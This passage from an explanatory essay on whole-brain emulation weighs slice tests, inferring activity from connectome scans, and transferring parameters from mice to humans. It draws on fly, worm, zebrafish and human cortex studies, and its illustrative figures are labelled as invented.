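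Even in a sample of one part in 1.2 million, how researchers choose the pieces matters more than the fraction, just as an opinion poll doesn't need to question most of a country. Suppose some feature that breaks the pipeline is present in a tenth of the brain. The chance that thirty slices from random places would all miss it is 0.9<sup>30</sup>, or about 4%. If the feature is present in only a thousandth of the brain, the chance is 0.999<sup>30</sup>, or 97%. A few dozen slices could therefore rule out common problems but would be nearly useless against rare ones. Some small regions, such as the groups of cells in the brainstem that keep a person awake, matter far more than their size suggests. The calculations above also assume that the slices come from random places, which isn't how surgeons take tissue.

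### Models fitted to slice data

Researchers have already used recordings from human slices to build models of small circuits. *In-silico EEG biomarkers of reduced inhibition in human cortical microcircuits in depression* describes one with 1,000 neurons in a virtual block of the second and third layers of the cortex. Eighty per cent are pyramidal neurons, and the rest belong to three inhibitory types. Each neuron has a realistic branching shape, divided into many electrical compartments. This makes the model much more detailed than the Fudan one, though the Fudan model has 86 million times as many neurons.

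The modellers adjusted the model's neurons until they fired like recorded human neurons, and adjusted its synapses to match recordings from pairs of human neurons. The model also reproduces a small circuit in which one pyramidal neuron fires repeatedly and makes an inhibitory neuron fire, which quiets another pyramidal neuron. The modellers then used the model to study how weaker inhibition, which they associate with depression, might change the brain waves recorded by electrodes on the scalp.

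That is a reasonable way to study depression, but it doesn't test the pipeline. The cell shapes and the synapse measurements came from different experiments, so the model doesn't represent any particular piece of tissue. Its match to the measurements used for fitting is weak evidence, like the Fudan model's 0.93.

Peng and colleagues trained still simpler networks to recognise spoken digits, to explore what the wiring they had found might be for. A network with few loops, like the human tissue, needed 25% fewer neurons than a random network of 200 to do equally well, while one with many two-way connections, like rodent tissue, needed twice as many. Peng and Mittermaier say they deliberately simplified the model, which uses firing rates rather than individual spikes and leaves out the different electrical types. The model suggests a purpose for the wiring, but nobody compared its activity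 with that of a slice.

### What a slice leaves out

Even a perfect result on a slice would leave a lot untested.

| Missing from a slice | Why the slice can't test it | A fault that could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range connections | Slicing cuts them | The software loses track of axons that cross the brain |
| Neuromodulators | Most of the cells that release them are elsewhere in the brain | The emulation is permanently agitated or barely responsive |
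| Sleep and waking | They involve the whole brain | The emulation can't sleep, or never properly wakes |
| Learning over days | A slice has no experiences to learn from | New memories fade overnight |
| Behaviour | A slice has no senses or muscles | Small errors add up once the emulation starts to move |
| Memory | Nobody can ask a slice what it remembers | The emulated person has lost years of their life |
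| Feeling | A slice can't report anything, and probably feels nothing | The emulation is in pain |

Some of these limitations have partial remedies. Researchers can add a neuromodulator to the fluid around a slice, but every neuron then receives it at a dose and time the researchers chose. They can also make a slice produce rhythms that resemble some of those in a living brain. But *Rhythmic network activity in human brain slices* warns that how a laboratory prepares a slice, records from it and triggers the activity influences which rhythms appear. A model that reproduced these rhythms might therefore be reproducing effects of the laboratory's methods.

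The last row also describes an advantage. If a slice and its model are too small to feel anything, researchers can test hundreds of faulty models without making any of them suffer. They wouldn't have that assurance with an emulated mouse. But the small size that makes slices fairly safe to experiment on also prevents them from revealing whether a complete emulation would suffer.

The invented calculation with twenty assumptions gives a rough idea of what slices might add. Tests on synthetic tissue covered eight of them and raised the chance that all twenty were right to about 50%. Suppose slices cover seven of the twelve biological assumptions, the ones about neurons, synapses and small circuits, and cut the chance of error on each from 5% to 1%. The chance that all twenty are right becomes 0.99<sup>15</sup> × 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 67%, the same as for emulating animals first. The two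 figures match only because both approaches cover fifteen assumptions. If slices covered only three, the figure would be 56%.

Both approaches leave five assumptions untested, but the assumptions differ, and that difference matters more than the percentages. Animal stages don't test the assumptions specific to humans, while synthetic tissue and slices don't test those about whole brains, such as whether the emulation can sleep or whether its neuromodulators work. If one of the whole-brain assumptions is wrong, nobody would find out until the first complete emulation was running, and on the direct route that emulation would be a person.

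### Whose tissue, and from where

Tissue from people who need brain surgery may differ from other people's because of the disease, the drugs they take, their age or the operation itself. Straehle and colleagues report that older patients had fewer dendritic spines, the small bumps on which many synapses sit, although excitatory signals between their neurons were largely unchanged. They also found differences between epilepsy patients taking antiseizure drugs and tumour patients taking steroids. The Harvard and Google sample looked normal under an ordinary microscope, but Shapson-Coe and colleagues could not exclude subtle effects of long-term epilepsy or its treatment.

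Epilepsy complicates testing models against human brain slices because it makes neurons fire too much, as they also do in a model with too little inhibition. *From mice to clinical relevance* reports that slices from epilepsy patients stay prone to epileptic discharges for days in culture. If a model of such a slice had a seizure, the seizure could be an error or an accurate reproduction of diseased tissue. Comparing the model with recordings from the same slice would show which. The danger is that a team might later use rules learned from these slices to model a healthy volunteer's brain.

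Surgeons don't remove brain tissue from healthy people, so good control groups are hard to find. *Pathological microcircuits and epileptiform events in patient hippocampal slices* used dense electrode arrays to record seizure-like activity in slices that all came from people with epilepsy. It compared slices in which certain added chemicals triggered this activity with slices in which they did not. Other groups compare epilepsy patients with tumour patients. A result that holds in both is unlikely to be explained by either disease, but it could still be related to whatever makes brain surgery necessary. Straehle and colleagues split slices from one patient between treatment and control, which removes differences between people but works only for experiments done after the operation.

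The limited choice of regions may be a more serious problem than disease. Much of the tissue comes from the temporal lobe because surgeons pass through it to reach the hippocampus, and they avoid areas that control movement or speech whenever they can. Connection rules differ widely between regions. Peng and Mittermaier cite studies that found that 12–16% of possible pairs of pyramidal neurons are connected in human cortex, but only about 1% in part of the hippocampus. A team that filled gaps in a hippocampus scan with rules learned from the cortex could therefore add more than ten times as many connections as it should, in a region that people need to form new memories.

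Donated brains could give researchers a wider choice of regions to scan. In *Volume electron microscopy reveals 3D synaptic nanoarchitecture in postmortem human prefrontal cortex*, Glausier, Bouchet-Marquis and colleagues (2024) imaged tissue from people who had died. Their measurements of its synapses agreed closely with those from experimental tissue unaffected by death and delay. But ordinary post-mortem tissue degrades too much for good tests of how neurons work, so researchers can't check scans of it against the tissue's activity.

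### Recording before the surgeon cuts

Some patients have electrodes placed in their brains before surgery so that doctors can find where their seizures start. Patients can talk, remember and sleep with the electrodes in place, and may be awake for much of that time. If the surgeon later removed the tissue around an electrode, researchers could fix and scan it. They would then have both the structure of a piece of human brain and a record of what some of its neurons did while the patient was awake. Peng and Mittermaier expect recordings from single neurons in patients to become increasingly feasible.

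The Freiburg group already does something similar. It applies magnetic pulses to a patient's brain through the skull before surgery, then examines the stimulated tissue after the surgeon removes it. Straehle and colleagues treat this as a supplement to experiments on slices, because they have less control over what happens in the patient and can't easily compare treated tissue with untreated tissue from the same person.

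Recordings before surgery would cover several things that slices leave out, including neuromodulators, sleep and behaviour. But they would be difficult to use to test an emulation. An electrode picks up spikes from nearby neurons but doesn't mark them, so researchers would have to identify those neurons in the scan. The electrode also damages tissue along its path, and doctors place electrodes where they suspect disease rather than where a modeller would want them.

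A deeper problem is that the model would lack the tissue's inputs. In a living patient, a cubic millimetre of cortex constantly receives signals along axons that begin elsewhere. A scan of the removed piece would show where these axons entered, but not what signals they carried. Without those signals, even a perfect model couldn't predict what the tissue was doing when the patient remembered a face. Researchers could instead stimulate the tissue through an electrode and use the model to predict only the first few milliseconds of the response, before much of the signal could leave and come back. That would be a good test of local wiring, but a slice can provide much the same test with less trouble.

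### Keeping a whole brain alive after death

The other way to narrow the gap is to restore some function to a whole brain after death. In 2019, a team at Yale University reported using a system called BrainEx to pump a blood substitute through the brains of pigs hours after their slaughter. The blood vessels and many of the cells began to work again. The team, which had added drugs to the fluid to keep the neurons quiet, saw no sign of the coordinated electrical activity across the brain that goes with awareness. Bexorg, a company that grew out of this work, has since used the approach to test drugs on donated human brains.

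A perfused brain keeps its long-range connections, so in principle researchers could stimulate one region and record the effect in another before scanning the whole organ. But this would work poorly in a brain full of drugs that suppress neurons. If researchers removed the drugs and coordinated activity returned, they might have a conscious human brain with no body and no way to communicate. Validation on slices is meant to avoid that risk, and few ethics committees would approve an experiment whose success might create such a brain.

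A more modest use, which seems easier to defend, would be to restore circulation with the drugs still present, cut the brain up and wash the drugs out of the separate slices. If human neurons recovered well enough, this could provide living slices from the brainstem and other places where surgeons rarely cut, including from people who never had epilepsy or a brain tumour. However, most donors would be older, and the neurons would already have spent some time without oxygen.

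## Can a brain's activity be worked out from its scan?

A team that skipped animal emulation would have a scan of a whole human brain but almost no recordings of its neurons. Living slices of other people's brains can show how human neurons tend to behave, but the team would still have to work out from the scan what the neurons in this particular brain did. One of the main reasons for starting with animals becomes much weaker if the team can do this. Otherwise, the emulation will contain billions of guesses, with no recordings to check them against.

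So far, researchers have used scans to predict the activity of several circuits in the fly, usually with the help of one or two facts that the scan did not contain. They have not been able to emulate the worm from its scans, although they have had its wiring for forty years.

### Different settings, same output

Suppose neuron A sends a signal of strength *x* to neuron B. B's output is *g* × *w* × *x*, where *w* is the weight of the synapse and *g* is B's gain, which is how strongly B responds to its input. A weight of 2 with a gain of 3 gives an output of 6*x*, and so does a weight of 3 with a gain of 2.

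| Situation | Weight 2, gain 3 | Weight 3, gain 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual signal from A (*x* = 1) | 6 | 6 |
| The signal from A doubles | 12 | 12 |
| A drug halves B's gain | 3 | 3 |
| A drug adds 1 to B's gain | 8 | 9 |
| A third neuron also sends B a signal of 1, through a synapse of weight 1 | 9 | 8 |

Someone who recorded A and B only in the first three situations could not tell the two versions apart, however long the recording. This is called underdetermination, which means that the evidence fits more than one model. The third row also shows that only some perturbations can distinguish the versions, because a drug that halves the gain halves both outputs. An emulation with the wrong pair of values might seem fine until the emulated person drank simulated coffee or walked into an unfamiliar room.

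The size of a synapse in a scan gives some idea of its weight. If the weight is 2, a single recorded output of 6 shows that the gain is 3. Without the recording, the gain would be unknown, because it depends largely on the cell's ion channels, which electron microscopes mostly miss.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, found the same problem in a model of a real circuit. They simulated three cells that produce a rhythm in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters, and tried a very large number of combinations of synapse strengths and neuron properties. Widely different combinations produced almost the same rhythm.

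This partly helps the direct route, because a team might not have to find the exact combination. But the values have to fit together. Suppose one person's neuron has a weight of 1 and a gain of 6, and another person's has a weight of 6 and a gain of 1. Both give an output of 6. Averaging the two people's values gives 3.5 for each and an output of 12.25, about twice what it should be. Rules learned from many people's slices could make the same error unless researchers measured weights and gains in the same neurons.

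*Connectomic Constraints on Computation in Feedforward Networks of Spiking Neurons* (2014) examines what a network with a given wiring diagram could never compute, whatever its neurons were like. It concludes that, for networks without loops, researchers need to know more about the neurons before they can work out such limits from the wiring.

### How many neurons would someone have to record?

Recordings from a few neurons can sometimes make up for what a scan leaves out. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied this with pairs of simulated networks. A "teacher" network stood in for a real brain, and a "student" network had the same wiring but did not start with the properties of the teacher's neurons, such as their gains. They trained the student to match the activity of some of the teacher's neurons, then checked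 whether its other neurons matched as well. Two of the teachers used wiring from real flies, one from a circuit that controls movement in the larva and the other from the system that tracks which way an adult fly is facing.

Their fuller paper, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, reports that the wiring alone often did not determine the activity, but that adding recordings from a small subset of neurons could. Without the wiring, the student failed to predict the activity of unrecorded neurons.

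The number of neurons that had to be recorded depended on the dimensionality of the activity, not on the size of the network. Dimensionality is roughly the number of independent patterns that combine to make up the activity. If the activity of a thousand neurons is always a combination of three patterns, recordings from three well-chosen neurons can show how strong each pattern is at any moment, and a model with the right wiring has a good chance of predicting the activity of the other 997.

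The estimates for small animals are encouraging. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) estimates about 30 dimensions for the worm and hundreds for the larval zebrafish. The estimates for the mouse are extrapolations and range from about 10,000 to about 1 million. The number of neurons required need not equal the number of dimensions, but 1 million is about the most neurons anyone has recorded at once in a mouse. A human brain would probably need more, and doctors can record from only a few tiny areas of it.

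The student's task was also unrealistically easy, because its wiring had no errors and it ran on the same kind of equations as its teacher. A pipeline tested on synthetic tissue may similarly share assumptions with the program that generated the tissue. A student missing a tenth of its synapses, or one whose teacher also used neuropeptides, might need many more recordings.

Defenders of the direct route can reasonably reply that they may not need a separate gain for every neuron. If the brain has 5,000 types of neuron, and neurons of the same type have much the same properties, researchers would need only 5,000 gains instead of 86 billion, and could measure many of them in brain slices. But this depends on how alike neurons of the same type are. If they differ in ways that compensate for differences in their synapses, as the stomach rhythm suggests they could, a table of 5,000 averages would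 leave out the variation that each circuit needs to work.

### Forty years with the worm's wiring

White and colleagues published the first wiring diagram of *C. elegans* in 1986. Zanichelli and colleagues describe it as a composite of five animals, with about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions and 2,000 connections from neurons to muscles. The diagram took fifteen years to make, and the team spent much of that time tracing neurons with coloured pens on printed images. Other groups have since mapped about ten more worms.

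Nobody has emulated a worm. The volunteer project OpenWorm began trying in 2011, and its simulated worm can crawl. But researchers had recorded the electrical behaviour of only a small subset of the worm's ion channels, so the project had to borrow values from related channels in other species. A more recent model, BAAIWorm, simulates 136 of the worm's roughly 300 neurons in detail, and its simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical. Its developers tuned the synapses until the correlations between neurons resembled those in recordings. This tuning improved the model, but it means the model doesn't show that the activity can be worked out from the wiring.

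The most direct evidence comes from the 2023 atlas of signal propagation. To make it, Randi and colleagues used light to activate one neuron at a time and filmed how the others responded. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, signals often did not travel as the wiring diagram predicted, because neurons also communicated outside synapses. Many of the fast effects depended on dense-core vesicles, small packets inside neurons that release neuropeptides.

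People who want to emulate animals first can fairly cite this as a warning. If 300 neurons contain such surprises, 86 billion probably do too, and researchers needed experiments on living worms to find them. The worm may be an unusually hard case, though, because few of its neurons fire spikes and it relies heavily on signals that bypass synapses. The wiring diagram also came from different worms than the ones recorded, and up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. Some of the mismatch may therefore be ordinary variation between animals, which scanning the recorded worm would remove.

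Predicting activity without using the wiring doesn't solve the problem either. Simeon and colleagues pooled recordings from 284 worms and trained neural networks to predict the activity that came next. The predictions stayed accurate for about 20 seconds. They estimated that extending this to about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

### What fly wiring can predict

The best evidence that a brain's activity can be worked out directly from its scan comes from flies. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues built a model with more than 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. They fitted only one number, which sets how strongly every synapse affects the next neuron. They chose it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fired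 at about 80% of its maximum rate. The rest of the model came from the wiring, standard values for fly neurons, and software predictions of which neurons excite and which inhibit. In experiments, 91% of 164 predictions about feeding and grooming were right.

This is impressive for a model that ignores most differences between neurons, and it suggests that in some circuits the gains don't matter much. However, the model's neurons are silent until stimulated, unlike a living fly's. The model also has no gap junctions and treats dopamine as ordinary excitation. The experiments mostly tested which neurons respond and which are needed for a behaviour, not the exact timing of their spikes. The 91% is also less impressive if a simple guess would have got many of the 164 right.

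The result of a test of this kind may not depend much on the exact wiring. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) reports that in a model of the fly larva's brain, the overall response depended on the number and strength of each neuron's connections. The exact wiring affected how inputs reached their targets and the patterns of activity in the mushroom body, a centre for learning and memory. If human brains are similar, a model could respond to the world in roughly the right way without preserving the person's memories.

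Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, supplied the missing values another way, by training their model on a visual task. The model has about 45,000 neurons in 721 repeating columns, each of which handles one small part of what the fly sees. Its wiring came from scans, and gene activity data showed which synapses excite and which inhibit. The team did not know the neurons' resting voltages, their time constants or the strength of a single synapse, so they let these values vary by cell type and adjusted them until the network could detect motion in film clips. The model's activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies, although the team never fitted it to recordings of neurons.

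In this case, the researchers used knowledge of the circuit's function in place of a recording. If they know that neuron B should give an output of 6, they can calculate its gain from its weight in the same way. This works for motion vision because researchers can specify the correct output for every frame of a film. Nobody can do that for a patch of frontal cortex, so the method might help a human emulation see well but not help much in reproducing the person's opinions. However, the team found that the method is more likely to work when each neuron connects to few of the others, and human neurons also connect to only a tiny share of the brain.

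*Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) makes a stronger claim for the wiring. But a worm's network can make a fly's body walk, so a network that can do a useful visual task doesn't necessarily do it the way the fly does.

Vishwanathan and colleagues found similar evidence in zebrafish. They built a simple model from about 3,000 neurons in the brainstem of one larva, and it correctly predicted how sensitivity to eye position varied within each group of neurons in 20 other fish. This supports the idea that structure can determine function, but it can't show that the scan captured anything specific to the first fish, because the test used different animals.

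A human volunteer could leave behind years of behaviour for modellers to use, and an experiment on fly courtship suggests that a model trained on behaviour can partly predict neural activity. Cowley and colleagues filmed 459 pairs of flies, silenced one of 23 types of visual neuron in some of the males, and trained a model to predict what each male did. The model's activity had a correlation of 0.35 with recordings from real neurons, which were not used to train it. But the experiment relied on silencing each type of neuron in turn, which nobody will do to a human volunteer.

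### The embodied fly of March 2026

Eon Systems appeared to go much further when it released a video of a virtual fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company connected a model with over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses to a fly body in a physics simulator. If the wiring had produced everything the virtual fly did, that would have been strong evidence that a scan is enough to work out a brain's activity.

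Eon's fly video didn't show whether the brain model's activity was right, because the movements were already written into the body model. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains that Eon combined existing models of the brain and the body, and that neuroscientists asked how the brain could control the legs when the system seemed to have no model of the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which has tens of thousands of neurons and controls much of its walking.

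Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who hope uploading will work. Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and a private adviser to Eon, said his most important advice had been not to claim an uploaded fly without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* Eon did not follow that advice. The Carboncopies Foundation responded by calling for agreed definitions and validation measures for each goal in brain emulation. For this goal, a useful measure would be the accuracy of predictions a company published before anyone recorded the fly.

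### Mapping is getting ahead of recording

As brains get bigger, researchers can map a larger share of them than they can record. Zanichelli and colleagues call this a fundamental asymmetry. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects, and recordings now collect about a hundred times as much information per second as they did in 2008. But a laboratory can slice, expand and image dead tissue for years, with as many microscopes as it can afford. It has to record a living brain while the brain is working, through tissue that scatters light, without harming the animal.

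Current projects aim to map 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, or 2–3% of the whole. Mapping an entire mouse brain, and eventually a human one, looks expensive but possible. Nobody has a comparable plan for recording every neuron in either. Researchers will therefore probably have complete maps of brains whose activity they have mostly never recorded. The "detail-first" strategy is an attempt to prepare for this by learning the rules that link structure to activity in animals small enough to record.

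The MICrONS project, which published its main results in 2025, filmed the activity of neurons in a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex and then scanned the tissue. The block contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Both wiring and recorded activity are available for nearly 12,000 excitatory neurons, according to *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*. The project's paper on wiring rules found that neurons are more likely to connect if they respond to similar sights. One connection reveals little about what a neuron does, but the thousands of inputs to a cortical neuron might together reveal a lot.

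Researchers have also used MICrONS wiring as a starting point for artificial networks, which then did better at decision-making tasks than networks without it. This shows that the wiring is useful, but not that the networks can predict what the mouse's neurons did. The MICrONS block is also only 0.2% of the brain, so a model of it would lack most of its long-distance inputs, as would a model of tissue removed from a patient.

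The 2026 review "Building digital twin brains at the limits of measurement", led by Ruohan Zhang, proposes a "measurement-defined emulation scale", according to The Brighter Side of News. The scale ranks a model by how much biological data constrains its neurons rather than by how many neurons it has. On this view, the Fudan model is only a partial counterpart of Feng's brain.

The review applies only partly to the direct route, because it is about "digital twins" of living people. A twin has to stay linked to its original through repeated measurements, as in a 2025 study in which researchers kept updating a model with recordings from macaques that were awake or under anaesthetic. A dead brain can be scanned in far more detail than a living one, which makes part of the problem easier. But a twin's developers can compare each prediction with what the brain does next and correct the model.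 After a destructive scan, the brain can't be measured again, so any error in the neurons' properties stays in the model unless the emulation's behaviour reveals it.

### What neuroscientists expect

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, asked neuroscientists whether someone could in principle recover long-term memories from the structure of a preserved brain. Most agreed that these memories depend mainly on the pattern and strength of connections between neurons rather than finer molecular details. But they disagreed about exactly which features store a memory, and the typical respondent put the chance that anyone could extract one from a static brain somewhat below 50%.

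These answers are more consistent than they seem. The information could be in the tissue even if nobody knows how to use it. An emulation might also succeed without anyone decoding a memory, because the emulated person would remember if the model ran correctly. The poll is about something nobody has tried, so it should count for less than the fly experiments. But a volunteer deciding whether to be scanned should know that many experts doubt a scan would be enough.

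### A test that could settle it

Defenders of the direct route can point out that researchers have predicted activity in parts of the fly from wiring plus one fitted number, or wiring plus a known task, without recording most of the neurons involved. Nobody expected a scan to show every property of every neuron, and better scans will show more proteins. Opponents can answer that each success needed information from living flies, and that no one has predicted the activity of a whole brain from its scan in any species. The opponents currently have the stronger argument. It supports recording and scanning more animals, but it doesn't show that researchers must finish a complete emulation at every stage from worm to monkey.

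A decisive test would extend the blind slice test to the whole brain of a fish or a fly that was not used to develop the method. One team would hide its recordings, including the responses to perturbations, and another would predict them from the scan. The second team would also compare its predictions with those from a model of a different animal. The best possible score would be how closely the animal's own responses match when it sees the same thing twice. Testing a model that was also fitted to 100 of the recorded neurons would show how much recordings improve the predictions.

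With invented correlations, the results might look like this:

| What the team compares with the recording | Scan is enough | Recordings also needed | Something is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second recording of the same animal | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Model from its own scan | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Model from another animal's scan | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Model from its own scan plus 100 recorded neurons | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.42 |

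The first result would be a major success for the direct route if it held up in several species. The second would be bad for it, because the hundred recordings wouldn't be available for a preserved human brain. In the third, even the recordings don't help much, so the model probably lacks some biology, as a worm model without neuropeptides does. Researchers could then add protein labels to the scan and try again.

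Perturbations are the most important part and the hardest to do at scale. A fly's brain has nearly 20 billion ordered pairs of neurons. Pospisil and colleagues propose testing only the pairs with a synapse between them, about 0.01% of the total, or roughly 2 million. After the worm atlas, though, it would be risky to leave out all the others. Testing a random sample of unconnected pairs would show how often signals travel without a synapse.

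A partial version of the test may be possible soon. The ZAPBench recordings cover two hours of brain activity in one larval zebrafish during nine tasks, and in September 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues expected a wiring map of the same fish to be available in about a year. Anyone will then be able to build a model from the scan and compare its activity with the recordings. Because the recordings are public, modellers could tune their models to them, knowingly or not. The recordings also come from a single fish and contain only about one image a second, too few to show individual spikes. Repeating the test on a second fish with unreleased recordings would make the result much more convincing.

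## Does success with an animal brain carry over to the human brain?

Suppose a team emulates fifty mice, every emulation passes a blind test against recordings the team has never seen, and the team then scans a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect work on small animals to reduce the risk of later work on larger brains, and it probably would for much of the pipeline. But many of the values in the mouse models would be wrong for a person, and a human scan would reveal only some of the errors.

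### Proving the pipeline and proving the parameters

A successful mouse emulation is evidence that the pipeline works, meaning that the fixative preserves synapses, the software traces axons, and the code computes the right equations. It is also evidence that the model's parameters are right, such as the number of ion channels in a certain type of neuron. The pipeline could work for every mammal even if the parameters are right only for mice. In the hypothetical calculation with twenty assumptions, animals and humans share fifteen, and the assumptions about parameters are the most likely to turn out not to be shared.

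What happens to a parameter in a human scan depends on how the pipeline gets it. Software can measure the length of a dendrite directly. Most ion channels aren't visible in an electron microscope image, so the software uses typical values for the cell type. It can also estimate a property it can't measure from one it can, such as a synapse's strength from its size.

Converted values are easy to mistake for measurements because they also change when the brain changes, unlike looked-up values. Suppose mouse synapses have a strength of 2 per unit of area and human synapses have a strength of 3 per unit of area (both numbers are invented). A program calibrated on mice would give each human synapse a strength based on its area and rank the synapses correctly, but make each one a third too weak.

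### Cell types and receptors

Hodge, Bakken and colleagues (2019), in *Conserved cell types with divergent features in human versus mouse cortex*, sorted human brain cells by the genes they use. They measured the RNA in 15,928 cell nuclei from eight people's middle temporal gyrus, a strip of cortex on the side of the brain. The nuclei fell into 75 types, of which 45 were inhibitory, 24 excitatory and 6 non-neuronal. All the major classes had counterparts in mice, but only seven types matched one to one.

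The proportions differ too. In layer 5 of the mouse cortex, about 20% of the excitatory neurons belong to a group that sends axons out of the cortex to deeper parts of the brain, compared with about 1% in the human samples. A pipeline tested on mice should detect this difference, because it traces and counts the cells in each new scan.

A team might have more trouble naming the cell types. In mice, the gene *Vipr2* marks chandelier cells, a type of inhibitory neuron, but Hodge and colleagues found that other genes mark them in humans. A team that relied on the mouse marker could miss these cells. It would probably discover the mistake, because chandelier cells contact other neurons at the start of the axon, and a good scan shows those contacts.

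*Morphoelectric and transcriptomic divergence of the layer 1 interneuron repertoire* (2023) describes inhibitory neurons in the outermost layer of human cortex that have no match in the same layer in mice. These neurons are a harder case for the software, which would give them another cell's properties if it always had to choose the nearest mouse type. If it could label them "unknown", the team would at least learn where its table had gaps.

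Receptors are the clearest example of a mouse value that could be carried into a human emulation unnoticed. Serotonin, a neuromodulator, acts through several kinds of receptor. Hodge and colleagues compared which cell types use each of 14,553 genes in humans and mice. Most serotonin receptor genes, including both genes for parts of one fast-acting receptor, were among the 10% that differed most. Electron microscopy wouldn't show these differences. A pipeline using a mouse table would put many receptors on the wrong cells, and the emulated person might respond abnormally whenever the simulated brain released serotonin.

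The comparison is weakened by its use of RNA, which is an imperfect guide to how many receptors a cell has, and by its choice of brain areas. Hodge and colleagues compared human temporal cortex with mouse visual and premotor cortex. They argue that areas of mouse cortex differ from each other much less than they differ from human cortex. The choice of areas is therefore unlikely to explain most of the result, though it could explain some of it.

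### Dendrites and ion channels

Beaulieu-Laroche, Toloza and colleagues (2018), in *Enhanced Dendritic Compartmentalization in Human Cortical Neurons*, recorded from the dendrites of large layer 5 neurons from rats and from people who had undergone brain surgery. They measured input resistance, which is how far the voltage shifts for a given current. In the far dendrites, the median was 15.7 megaohms in rats and 35.1 in humans, so a steady current of 100 picoamperes would shift the voltage by about 1.6 millivolts in the rat dendrite and 3.5 in the human one.

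Human dendrites seem to have fewer open channels through which current can leak. The current through HCN channels, one of the main types, was 13.1 picoamperes in patches of rat membrane and 4.6 in human patches of similar size. The human patches came from only two patients, but the difference is large.

The researchers then lengthened the main dendrite of a computer model of a rat neuron to human size, which is very close to what a pipeline with a rat's channel table would do. When they kept the rat's density of channels, the far dendrites and the cell body remained too closely linked. The model behaved like the recorded human neurons when they instead spread the rat's original number of channels over the longer dendrite.

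A pipeline tested on rats would measure the longer human dendrite correctly but give it too many ion channels. The emulated neuron would look right in every picture but might, for example, fire too many rapid bursts of spikes. When the cell body received a current just strong enough to make the neuron fire, most of the rat neurons fired in bursts, but few of the human ones did.

Adjusting for size wouldn't necessarily help. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying the Evolution of Connectivity in the Human Cortex* notes that layer 5 neurons with longer dendrites are more excitable in mouse visual cortex. Human layer 5 neurons have much longer dendrites than rodent ones but are less excitable. Using the mouse relationship to correct for dendrite length would therefore make the error worse.

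Testing more species might not have revealed the problem either. In 2021 the same laboratory compared layer 5 neurons from ten mammals, from the tiny Etruscan shrew to the macaque and the human. MIT News' *Study finds a striking difference between neurons of humans and other mammals* reports that in nine of the species, bigger neurons had a higher density of channels, which kept the number of channels in a given volume of cortex about the same. Human neurons had far fewer channels than expected for their size.

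After nine species had followed the rule, a formula from the mathematician Laplace would give the tenth a (9 + 1)/(9 + 2), or 91%, chance of following it, assuming no prior knowledge of how often species break such rules. The tenth species was humans, and they were the exception. The human tissue came from people with epilepsy, so disease might explain part of the exception, although Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues say there is no concrete evidence so far that disease or treatment changes the basic physiology of cortical neurons.

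Other differences might require a new mechanism in the model. *Are Human Dendrites Different?* (Fişek and Häusser, 2020) discusses a study by Gidon and colleagues in which the dendrites of human layer 2 and 3 neurons produced calcium spikes that shrank as the stimulating current grew. In a simplified model, one such dendrite could compute "exclusive or" by itself. One of the practice circuits for the Brain Emulation Challenge uses seven neurons for the same computation.

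No choice of parameters lets a simple integrate-and-fire neuron fire for either of two inputs alone but stay silent when both arrive. Each input alone must bring the neuron to its threshold, so both together must push it well past. If the brain uses these calcium spikes, a pipeline that passed its mouse tests with simple neurons would fail on human ones, however it was tuned.

Nobody knows yet how much this matters in a living brain. Fişek and Häusser say that similar spikes occur in rodents, and that the human ones may differ in kind or only in degree. They also point out that some studies seem to conflict. Gidon and colleagues found that human dendrites in layers 2 and 3 were more excitable than rodent ones, while Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues found that those in layer 5 were less excitable. Even if both findings are right, no single correction will account for the differences between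 rodent and human neurons.

The required level of detail may also differ between species, which is a problem for the "detail-first" strategy. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* describes an increased number of semi-independent compartments in human dendrites. *Dendritic shaft constrictions shape synaptic integration in neurons* reports many narrow points along human dendrites that might divide them further. A scan could show these points, but a model that treated each branch as a smooth tube would omit them. Even if experiments correctly showed that ten compartments are enough for a mouse neuron, ten could be too few for a human one.

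Learning rules are even harder to check. *Diversity amongst human cortical pyramidal neurons revealed via their sag currents* mentions that human and rodent cortex have different rules for how the timing of spikes changes a synapse. A fixed brain shows its synapses at only one moment, so researchers have to find these rules some other way. A human emulation with rodent rules might have all its old memories and behave normally at first, but form new memories badly.

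### Wiring

A human scan helps most with wiring, because the pipeline measures wiring anew in each scan. *Connectomic comparison of mouse and human cortex* (Loomba et al., 2022) reconstructed pieces of cortex from two people and a macaque and compared them with five samples from mice. The human tissue came from tumour operations rather than epilepsy surgery, which avoided the effects of long-term epilepsy medication.

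Macaques and humans had about 2.5 times the mouse's share of inhibitory neurons, but the balance of excitatory and inhibitory inputs to excitatory neurons was nearly the same. Many of the extra inhibitory neurons connected to other inhibitory neurons instead. This inhibitory-to-inhibitory network was about ten times larger in human cortex than in mouse cortex, and Loomba and colleagues describe it as virtually absent in mice.

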